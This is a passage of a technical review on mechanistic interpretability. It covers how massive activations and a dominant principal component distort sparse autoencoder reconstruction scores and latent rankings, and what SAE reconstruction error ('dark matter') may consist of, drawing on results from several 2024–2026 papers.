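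| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. For Qwen3-8B, the choice of text makes a large difference, as we would expect if code uses only some of the model's features.

### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan measured the residual stream in the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, on Wikipedia text. The first principal component's share of the energy ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

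Training creates this concentration. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. Its share stays near 93% through the middle of the network and is back at 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, the share never exceeds about 5%.

Massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, can make the first principal component (PC1) hold most of the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens lie 50 times as far out as ordinary tokens, all in the same direction. They add $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 \approx 25$ units of variance along that direction, compared with about 1 unit for all other variation combined. PC1 then has 96% of the variance, even though 99% of tokens are ordinary.

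The same stream can have an effective rank near 90% partly because Wang and colleagues compute it from singular values, which makes one huge variance count for much less. If the first of 4,096 directions has 97% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 2,756, or 67% of the dimensions. It would be 1.5 if computed from variances.

But 67% is the highest value possible with 97% of the variance on PC1, because any less even division of the remainder would lower it. Wang and colleagues report 88% for Llama-3.1-8B, so singular values can't be the whole explanation. (For the PC1 share in Qwen-2.5-7B, the ceiling would be about 12%.)

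Outlier removal accounts for the rest. Wang and colleagues drop activations whose norm is more than five standard deviations from the mean. If a share $f$ of tokens has one large norm and the others all have the same small norm, the large norms are $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 5 whenever $f$ is below about 3.8%, however large the outliers are. Delisle and Tan count 1.4% of tokens as large in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so such a filter would remove nearly all of them. It can still miss some outliers when their norms vary, because the largest ones inflate the standard deviation. That might explain the low figure in Qwen3-4B, though nobody seems to have checked.

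Delisle and Tan tested the effect of outliers by leaving out the first token of each text. The PC1 share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. It stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and at 92% in Pythia-1.4B, because those models also have massive activations at later positions. Excluding the first token, a common precaution, is therefore enough only for some models.

PC1's share depends on how the text is sampled, including its length, as well as on the model. In Pythia-160M, the share was 88% for 128-token chunks, 67% for 512-token chunks and 33% for 2,049-token contexts, presumably because long contexts contain fewer massive activations per token.

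An earlier survey, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), probably picked up the same effect. It counted how many principal components are needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again near the end, and the drop coincides with outlier coordinates. The largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama. Llama and Gemma showed no sharp drop, probably because the survey sampled activations only at words, and in these two models the largest activations normally occur on a special start token, which isn't a word.

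### How massive activations arise

The mechanism starts in one or a few early MLP layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces it to SwiGLU, the form of MLP that most current models use, which multiplies two linear functions of its input after passing one of them through a smooth nonlinearity. The nonlinearity leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so doubling an input along a direction that drives both functions roughly quadruples the output. The first token, and sometimes delimiters such as full stops, align with such a direction and produce huge values. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so these values persist until one of those layers cancels them.

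Other papers also attribute massive activations to the MLP but differ on the details. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the jump to a single layer, where the MLP creates the large values and the normalisation step before it sets their scale. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and that massive activations appear once the value of one MLP input coordinate passes a threshold. All three explanations could be partly right, since a trigger direction might lie almost entirely along one coordinate in some models and not in others.

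The model uses these values for attention. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so many heads put the excess weight on a fixed token, called an attention sink. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it. When a token has a few enormous coordinates, this rescaling produces almost the same vector regardless of the text, which gives the heads a stable target.

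PC1 is therefore important to the model but carries little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the overall average, the next-token loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they used the average for that token position instead, Llama's loss did not change, so nearly all the useful information in its PC1 is about token position. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44. They also trained linear classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion on Llama's activations. The classifiers were 86.4% accurate with or without PC1, and 38% accurate with PC1 alone.

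### How one direction flatters SAE scores

Reconstruction error along PC1 and error in all other directions are perpendicular, so they add. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the overall FVU is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs of Delisle and Tan reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and error along it makes up less than 0.3% of their total error. Dropping the first term gives

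$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so the headline score understates the content error by a factor of about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1. The table also gives results for four other models and their top-50 overlap, which the next part explains.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Top-50 overlap between seeds | Top-50 overlap with PC1 bypassed |
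|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 92% | 94.5% |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAE is over 100 times better than the Gemma SAE. By content FVU it is worse.

Many published SAEs avoid the problem through preprocessing. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs exclude special tokens or rescale each activation, and Delisle and Tan found that their median ratios of content to total FVU were 1.02 to 1.05. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 on all tokens, but about 1.03 in the early and middle layers after they removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme norms, as Qwen Scope's own training did. Anyone reporting an FVU should therefore say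 which tokens it covers and how the evaluation scaled their activations.

### Why the top-ranked latents change between seeds

Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when one latent is set to zero. Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked latents were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and counted a latent as shared if some latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 top-ranked latents were shared, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

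The explanation is that a TopK SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The two latents

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

each with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, add up to exactly $a v$, because their $u$ parts cancel. TopK restricts only the number of active latents, so it has no preference between this pair and a single latent along $v$, provided that it has latents to spare. Each seed ends up with a different set, and Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles.

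The same cancellation makes tiles look important. With $\theta = 80°$, each tile has only 3% of its squared length along PC1. Removing both tiles causes an error of $a^2$, the whole PC1 component, while removing one causes an error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta) \approx 8.3a^2$, because nothing cancels the other tile's component along $u$. Removing one tile can therefore do more damage than removing both. In four of the affected models, deleting only the parts of the top latents that lie outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the damage, even though it left the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged.

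Tiles make up only about 1% of the latents in use, but on tokens with massive activations, tiles and other PC1-aligned latents fill about 63 of the 64 active slots.

Penalizing the size of the strengths should remove the ambiguity, since the two tiles need a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$ ($5.8a$ in the example), while an aligned latent needs only $a$. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the overlap of the top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed L0 and content FVU by less than 1%. Classic SAEs with a ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty had an overlap of 95–100% in every model. The instability therefore comes from massive activations combined with an objective that doesn't penalize magnitude.

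The result also depends partly on the ablation method. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's strength with another of its own non-zero values instead of zero, the top-50 overlap was already 83% in GPT-2 but still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first token out of the ranking loss also raised GPT-2's overlap, from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining.

To fix this, they subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The overlap of the top 50 rises to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU falls by a third, from 33% to 22%, and the loss the SAE adds to the model falls by 44%. Elsewhere, content FVU falls by only 0.8–4.9%. For an existing SAE, excluding latents with more than 1% of their squared length along PC1 from the ranking gives a similar overlap.

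The new rankings are more useful as well as more stable. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from each top 50 and tried to use them to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was zero with the original ranking and 37.5% with the bypass. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 64% with either ranking, as expected, since the original ranking was already sound.

With the bypass, between 44% and 68% of all latents recur across seeds, about the same as without it. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unstable, but most of the disagreement between SAEs has another cause.

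### Power-law spectra in feed-forward layers

The hidden activations of an MLP, or feed-forward layer, are the neuron values between its two matrix multiplications. Their spectrum is between flat and dominated by one direction. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters. They describe the spectrum as a power law in which the $k$-th largest variance is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 1.1 to 1.3.

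For $\alpha = 1.2$ and 4,096 directions, the variances $1, 2^{-1.2}, 3^{-1.2}, \dots$ sum to 4.64. The top direction therefore has $1/4.64$, or 22%, of the total. The first 410 sum to 4.09, so the top tenth of the directions has 88%. Whether this counts as low-rank depends almost entirely on the measure:

| Measure | Result | Share of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from singular values | about 2,590 | 63% |
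| Directions needed for 88% of the variance | 410 | 10% |
| Effective rank from variances | about 112 | 2.7% |
| Participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$ | about 16 | 0.4% |

Jha and Reagen use the last two measures, which they call soft and hard rank. Widening the feed-forward layer mostly added directions with little energy. Soft rank grew almost in proportion to the width, with fitted exponents of 0.87 to 1.07, while hard rank grew much more slowly, with noisy exponents of 0.41 to 0.60. In the largest model, an eightfold increase in width raised soft rank from 221 to 1,777 and hard rank from 20 to 80.

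A single exponent describes these layers only roughly. In the largest model, at a width of 3,072, the typical layer had a soft rank of 717 and a hard rank of 29. A pure power law with $\alpha = 1$ would give about 360 and 45, and changing $\alpha$ moves both numbers in the same direction, so no value fits both. The measured spectra seem to have a few stronger directions and a longer tail than a power law would give. It is also unclear whether the exponent holds for models hundreds of times larger.

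In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) report that in Google's Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters), the effective rank of feed-forward activations is a smaller share of their dimension in larger models. They also set the smallest entries of each activation to zero until the model lost 1% of its performance. They could generally zero more entries in larger models, and could zero the most in the hidden activations. This second test is closer to what this report means by sparsity, since different tokens can keep different entries.

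### Which sites are low-rank?

Energy is most clearly concentrated in attention outputs. Their effective rank is low even by the measure that gives weak directions the most weight, and the model's loss depends little on the remaining directions. Hidden feed-forward activations have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so they are low-rank if directions are weighted by energy but fairly spread out if every direction in use counts equally. MLP outputs are spread out in most models.

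Nearly all of the residual stream's energy lies along one direction when massive activations are included, but in most models the energy is spread out once they are excluded. The loss test suggests that the low-energy directions matter, since a model needs about 97% of the dimensions to recover 99% of its performance. A method that keeps only the high-energy directions would therefore discard information that the model uses.

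A component can write a low-rank output and still raise the effective rank of the residual stream. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream's effective rank through the layer where it is lowest, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention, whose output is low-rank, raised it by about 5%, and the MLP, whose output is high-rank, lowered it by about 7%, with the same signs on all three datasets. The change depends on which directions receive the new energy. A small low-rank addition along weak directions evens out the spectrum, while an MLP that adds to an already dominant direction makes it more unequal.

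Delisle and Tan also compared how well three methods describe the content outside PC1 using 64 numbers per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 64 strongest remaining principal components leave 69% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token leaves 59%, and a standard SAE leaves 25%. The residual stream therefore isn't low-rank once PC1 is removed, but it does have structure, because a learned dictionary describes it much better than 64 principal components do. Across the models compared, the SAEs still miss between 12% and 32% of the content.

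## What do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". It is large in some models. The SAEs of Delisle and Tan miss up to a third of the variance outside the first principal component, although massive activations can hide this in the overall score. The missing part might consist of features that the SAE hasn't learned, mistakes it makes with features it has learned, or structure that has no sparse code. A larger SAE would help with unlearned features, and a better-trained one would help with the mistakes, but neither would help much with structure that has no sparse code.

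### Why sparsity rules drop spread-out energy

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a simple model in which an activation has a concentrated part and a spread-out part:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

The direction $v_1$ is a cue, such as the word "wait", which often appears when a language model reasons step by step. The vector $g$ is Gaussian, with an average energy of 1 shared equally among $k-1$ other directions. It stands for the many ways in which the same piece of reasoning can vary. The dictionary $W$ contains all $k$ directions and they are perpendicular, so without a sparsity penalty the reconstruction would be perfect. The code $z$ minimises

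$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, each coordinate can be solved separately. With the penalty, the best strength is the coordinate's value moved toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the value's magnitude is smaller than that.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If one unit of energy lies along a single direction, its coordinate is 1, and subtracting the threshold leaves 0.7. If the same energy is spread over 100 Gaussian coordinates, each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and must be more than three standard deviations from zero to exceed the threshold. Only about 0.3% of them do, and on roughly three tokens in four, none do. The code therefore keeps 49% of the energy when it is concentrated and about 0.04% when it is spread out.

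The general result is that the average energy recovered from the spread-out part is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $u$ is the threshold measured in standard deviations. In the example $u$ is 3 and the bound is 0.3%. With 200 directions instead of 100, it falls to about 0.002%.

Rules that don't shrink the surviving values lose less of the spread-out energy. In the same example, a JumpReLU SAE, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, would keep about 3% of it. TopK with five slots for the 100 coordinates would keep about 28%. But one slot would keep all of the energy if it lay along a single direction. Ma and colleagues prove an analogous theorem for TopK.

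The theorem assumes one dictionary direction per dimension, but real SAEs have many more. In 100 dimensions, a random direction overlaps a given unit vector by more than 0.3 about 0.1% of the time, so a dictionary of 16,384 random directions would have around 20 latents above that threshold on a typical token. A wide SAE can therefore recover some of the dense energy, but only by covering the space with arbitrary directions.

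Ma and colleagues also tested supposed "reasoning features" in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they chose the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and other text, then inserted a few tokens that strongly activate each latent into text without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the latents. For the others, a language model wrote counterexamples, and no latent met their definition of a reasoning feature. We would expect this if SAEs keep cues and drop spread-out variation, but the experiments don't measure how much energy the SAEs dropped, and the Gaussian part of the model is an assumption.

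A sparsity penalty can also leave out ordinary features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that an optimal dictionary with an $\ell_1$ penalty can leave structure in the reconstruction error whenever capturing that structure would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. A rare or weak feature may be left out for this reason even if it is a single direction. Finding structure in the error therefore doesn't show that the structure is dense.

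### The constant term in the scaling law

If SAEs simply hadn't learned enough features, the error should keep falling as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted the error as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once $k$. The fit has the form

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

The error $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The first term goes to zero as the dictionary size $n$ grows, but $B(k)$ does not depend on $n$. Including $B(k)$ substantially improved the fit.

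Their published coefficients give an idea of how large the constant is. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of 34% for 131,072 latents and 23% for 16 million, of which the constant is 18 percentage points. At 16 million latents, the constant therefore makes up about three-quarters of the predicted error. Allowing more active latents helps only a little: going from 32 to 256 lowers the constant from 20% to 17%. (The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions.)

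The remaining reconstruction error affects the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the language-modeling loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream is so destructive.

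Gao and colleagues initially expected no constant term in the loss, because an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct anything. They don't claim to fully understand why the constant appears, but they suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the less structured ones improves more slowly as the dictionary grows. At the extreme, some of the activation could be unstructured Gaussian noise.

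For SAEs trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active latents, the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. At these rates, a 128-fold increase in $n$ reduces the error by only 18% on Gaussian noise but by 72% on GPT-2 activations. If activations were a mixture of such noise and more structured data, the error from the noise would hardly change over any practical range of sizes, and it would appear as a constant in a fitted curve.

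The constant comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, and a term that falls slowly would be hard to distinguish from one that never falls, so the constant isn't a proven lower limit on the error. The Gaussian noise experiment shows that dense structure could produce the pattern, but so could other structure that SAEs learn slowly.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 by fitting scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the 2B and 9B models. The exponent for 50 active latents was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 when measured five-sixths of the way through the network, where Gao and colleagues had measured GPT-4. The rate of improvement is therefore similar in the two model families, although it varies considerably between layers.

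The evidence for the constant is thinner. Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two comparable sizes, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a slow decline from a floor. Zaher and colleagues could fit a constant at only six layers. They found higher floors where the activations had more dimensions locally and were more strongly curved, so curved features may also explain part of the error. They caution that the amount of training differed between SAE sizes, and that nobody knows whether the floor would persist for an unlimited dictionary.

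### Predicting the error from the activation

The scaling law describes the error with a single number, but in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error vector itself. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

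A regression on the activation predicted the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction error. It explained 70–95% of the variance across SAE sizes, sparsity levels and models, although accuracy was lower in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

A linear probe can predict a vector's squared length exactly if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features, and a probe equal to the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its $s_i$, gives that number. If the autoencoder's error consists of unlearned features like these, the activation also contains them, and a probe can add up their squared strengths. The squared length of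 the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, as we would expect on this account.

I don't think this test can settle much alone. The error could be pure noise that is larger on some kinds of text, such as code. A probe could detect the kind of text from the activation and so predict the length of the noise without predicting anything about its direction.

A second regression addressed this by predicting the whole error vector with a matrix $M$:

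$$x - \hat{x} = Mx + r(x).$$

Engels and colleagues call $Mx$ the linear error and the remainder $r(x)$ the nonlinear error. The matrix explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for SAEs with more latents or more latents active at once. The cosine similarity between $Mx$ and $x$ was only about 0.5, so the regression was not just correcting SAE reconstructions that were too short. In that case, $Mx$ would point in almost the same direction as $x$.

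If an SAE fails to reconstruct a fixed subspace, the resulting error would be a linear function of the input, because projection is linear. This applies whether the subspace contains a few rare features or a dense signal.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents fixed, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance as the SAEs grew wider. For example, suppose a small SAE has an FVU of 30% and half of its error is linear, while a wider SAE has an FVU of 20% and a quarter of its error is linear. The nonlinear error is then 15% of the total variance in both cases. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. In some other layers it also declined somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available there.

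On individual tokens too, the linear error shrank as the SAE grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. Multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant gave good predictions of a larger SAE's errors, so larger SAEs mostly make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

If these trends continue for very large SAEs, the total error would level off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain at any practical size. This is an extrapolation, like the constant in the GPT-4 scaling law, and it has the same weakness.

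### Do the two parts of the error differ?

A regression will split any vector into a predictable part and a remainder, so Engels and colleagues ran further tests of whether the split is meaningful.

They first repeated the squared-length test on each part of the error, for 329 SAEs. The length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

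They then trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents, and another on the nonlinear part. They chose this SAE because the two parts of its error were about equal in size. The new SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. A language model wrote explanations of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, then used the explanations to predict when the latents would activate. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for the linear error.

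These differences are in the expected direction but small. An FVU of 0.59 also means that the second SAE captured 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that error has some structure. Some of this structure may come from the first SAE giving its active latents the wrong strengths. Such errors are a sparse sum of the first SAE's own directions, so another SAE could learn them.

To test how much each part of the error matters to the model, they added it to the reconstruction and inserted the sum into the forward pass. They then measured how much this recovered of the next-token performance lost with the reconstruction alone. Both parts improved the model's predictions, each by about as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

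### What might the nonlinear error be?

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which might be noise, nonlinear features or anything else without a sparse code. An SAE learns the most common features imperfectly. Its error then has three sources:

$$\text{error} = \text{missing features} + \text{introduced error} + \text{dense component}.$$

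Introduced error is the difference between the learned features' true contribution and the SAE's reconstruction of it. It could come from wrong feature strengths or wrong feature directions. The table shows how each should behave under this model.

| Source of error | With a wider SAE | With a better encoder and the same dictionary | Predictable with a linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Shrinks | Little change | Mostly, if they overlap little with learned features |
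| Introduced error | Roughly constant | Shrinks if the strengths are wrong, but not if the directions are | Assumed not |
| Dense component | Shrinks very slowly, if at all | Little change | Yes, if it has its own subspace |

Engels and colleagues suggest that missing features and the dense component are mostly in the linear error, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. If so, the evidence for a dense component would be the linear error that remains in very large SAEs, not the nonlinear error that stays constant as SAEs grow.

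A test of the method fed the outputs of a Gemma Scope SAE back through the same SAE, because those outputs are sparse sums of known directions. Hiding some latents imitated missing features, adding Gaussian noise to the input imitated a dense component, and adding noise to the output imitated introduced error. The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

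The check failed on a different kind of data, sums of about 100 active features drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The method found nonlinear error in these sums even with no added noise. Removing more features first raised the apparent nonlinear error, then lowered it.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) error that a linear map fails to predict from the activation can still consist of ordinary linear features. Suppose that the learned and missing features are unrelated and that both fill all dimensions evenly, with the missing ones contributing a share $q$ of the variance. The activation is the sum of the two parts, and no direction separates them, so the map's best prediction of the missing part is $q$ times the activation. This prediction explains a share $q$ of the error. The remaining error, which appears nonlinear, is $q(1-q)$ of the total variance and peaks when half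 of the variance is missing. If the SAE misses 20% of the variance, this method would label 4 percentage points as linear error and 16 as nonlinear, even though all of the missing features are linear.

The nonlinear error in real models could therefore include missing features that overlap heavily with learned ones, as we would expect from superposition. But this can't easily explain all the results. In the SAE that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, half of the error was linear, which under the even-filling assumption would require the SAE to miss half of the variance. The calculation also predicts that the nonlinear error falls from 21% to 16% as the missing share falls from 30% to 20%, but the measured nonlinear error hardly changed. Real errors probably occupy some directions much more than others.

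### Do better encoders help?

If an SAE has the right dictionary but its encoder picks the wrong latents or strengths, a slower, more careful search should reduce the error. Engels and colleagues tested this with gradient pursuit, which chooses latents greedily for each activation, while keeping the original dictionary and number of active latents. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suggest that the search mainly fixes easy mistakes, such as strengths that are too small.

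This is evidence against the simplest version of the encoder explanation, though a greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the best code. The search also leaves the dictionary's directions unchanged, and if the nonlinear error comes from wrong directions, no encoder could remove it.

Predicting the error from other SAEs worked better. The outputs of SAEs on the previous layer and on the attention and MLP outputs explained 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but much of that may follow from how the error is defined. The reconstruction equals the activation minus the linear and nonlinear errors, so it already contains the quantity being predicted.

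### Are SAE errors pathological?

Researchers also dispute whether SAE errors do more damage than their size would suggest. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they do, as Engels and colleagues recount. The experiment measures how much the model's output changes when an activation is replaced with its SAE reconstruction, and again when it is replaced with a random vector equally far from the original activation. The reconstruction does more damage, and Zaher and colleagues describe the difference in loss as several-fold, varying by layer. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive.

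Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and later Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, changed the comparison by moving the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations instead of in a random direction. According to Engels and colleagues, the effect then disappeared.

It matters whether an SAE's error is compared with a random step or with the difference between two real activations, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that 10% of the directions hold 90% of the variance. On average, a random step puts only 10% of its energy into those directions, while the difference between two real activations puts 90% there. If the model depends mostly on these high-variance directions, the random step will do little harm. An SAE's error is part of a real activation, so it is likely to lie in these directions too.

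I think the follow-ups largely remove the case for calling the errors pathological, though they don't show that the errors are harmless. An SAE error disturbs the model about as much as a step of the same length toward another real activation, as we would expect if the SAE were losing the kind of information the model normally uses. The comparison can't identify the lost information, because missing features and dense structure would both lie in directions that real activations occupy.

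### Error nodes in circuit analysis

Circuit analysis tries to trace a model's output back to the internal parts that cause it. When researchers use SAE latents as those parts, they have to decide what to do with the error, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A common solution, from Samuel Marks and colleagues, is to write each activation as the decoded latents plus an error term, often called an error node. The sum is exact, so the model behaves normally until someone removes a latent or the error term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this method.

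*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tests latents that are active when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The study encodes an activation, sets the chosen latents to zero, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error. On one task, removing nine latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents that activate with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

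Because the error is still included, the drop must come from removing the latents, not from a bad reconstruction. This is good evidence that the nine latents are necessary for the task, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient, because the error may carry other information required for the task. A circuit with large error nodes is incomplete in the same way.

If a model gets worse when researchers remove the SAE's reconstruction error, the error may contain information that later layers use, or the reconstruction may be unlike any activation those layers normally receive. The second problem could grow when researchers replace activations with SAE reconstructions at several layers at once, since later layers then receive inputs that the previous SAEs have distorted.

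An SAE with a lower FVU can still leave out more of what the model uses. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each layer's activation that a linear map can predict from earlier layers, trains an SAE on the rest, and then adds the predictable part back. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but better preserved the model's next-token performance when they replaced several layers together.

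### Which explanations survive?

Missing features account for part of the error. The linear error shrinks as SAEs grow, as we would expect if larger SAEs learned features that smaller ones lacked. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found more direct examples in SAEs trained on general web text and tested on computer code. Their error contained structure, most clearly around whitespace, that a dictionary trained on code could have captured.

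*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data need more active latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. Error measured on ordinary text may therefore understate the error on the unusual inputs that researchers most want to explain.

Gradient pursuit helped so little that a weak encoder paired with a good dictionary seems to explain only a small part of the error. A bad dictionary is much harder to rule out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, a BatchTopK SAE, matched only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE trained on the same data recovered 99.9% of them.

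An SAE can therefore leave a third of the variance unexplained even when a sparse code exists and another SAE can find it. JumpReLU, the type of SAE used in Gemma Scope, was among the three types that failed. When some features were more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this synthetic data, but the result undermines the three-part error model's assumption that SAEs learn the common features approximately correctly.

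The same concern may apply to real models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that SAEs whose directions barely change from their random initial values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right dictionary, and so also weak evidence that whatever the dictionary misses has no sparse code.

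Neural networks may contain structure that has no sparse code, but this is unproven. The best evidence is that total error seems to level off as SAEs grow in both GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and that in Gemma 2 it seems to level off above the nonlinear error. Nobody seems to have split the error into linear and nonlinear parts again for the SAEs released in 2026, and the range of available SAE sizes is still too narrow to show that the leveling off is permanent.

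If the remaining linear error is dense, it should be easier to study, because a linear map can predict it well only if the error is concentrated in directions that the learned features mostly avoid. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest giving SAEs a low-rank dense channel alongside the sparse latents, so that the SAE doesn't have to build a dense signal out of sparse parts.

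## Do models carry a dense, low-rank component that sparse methods miss?

A low-rank channel alongside an SAE is useful only if activations contain a dense signal that fits in a few dimensions. The main clue that they do is that a few SAE latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some on nearly half, while most are active on a tiny share. Researchers disagree about whether these dense latents are artefacts of SAE training or real signals in the model.

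### The case for penalising them

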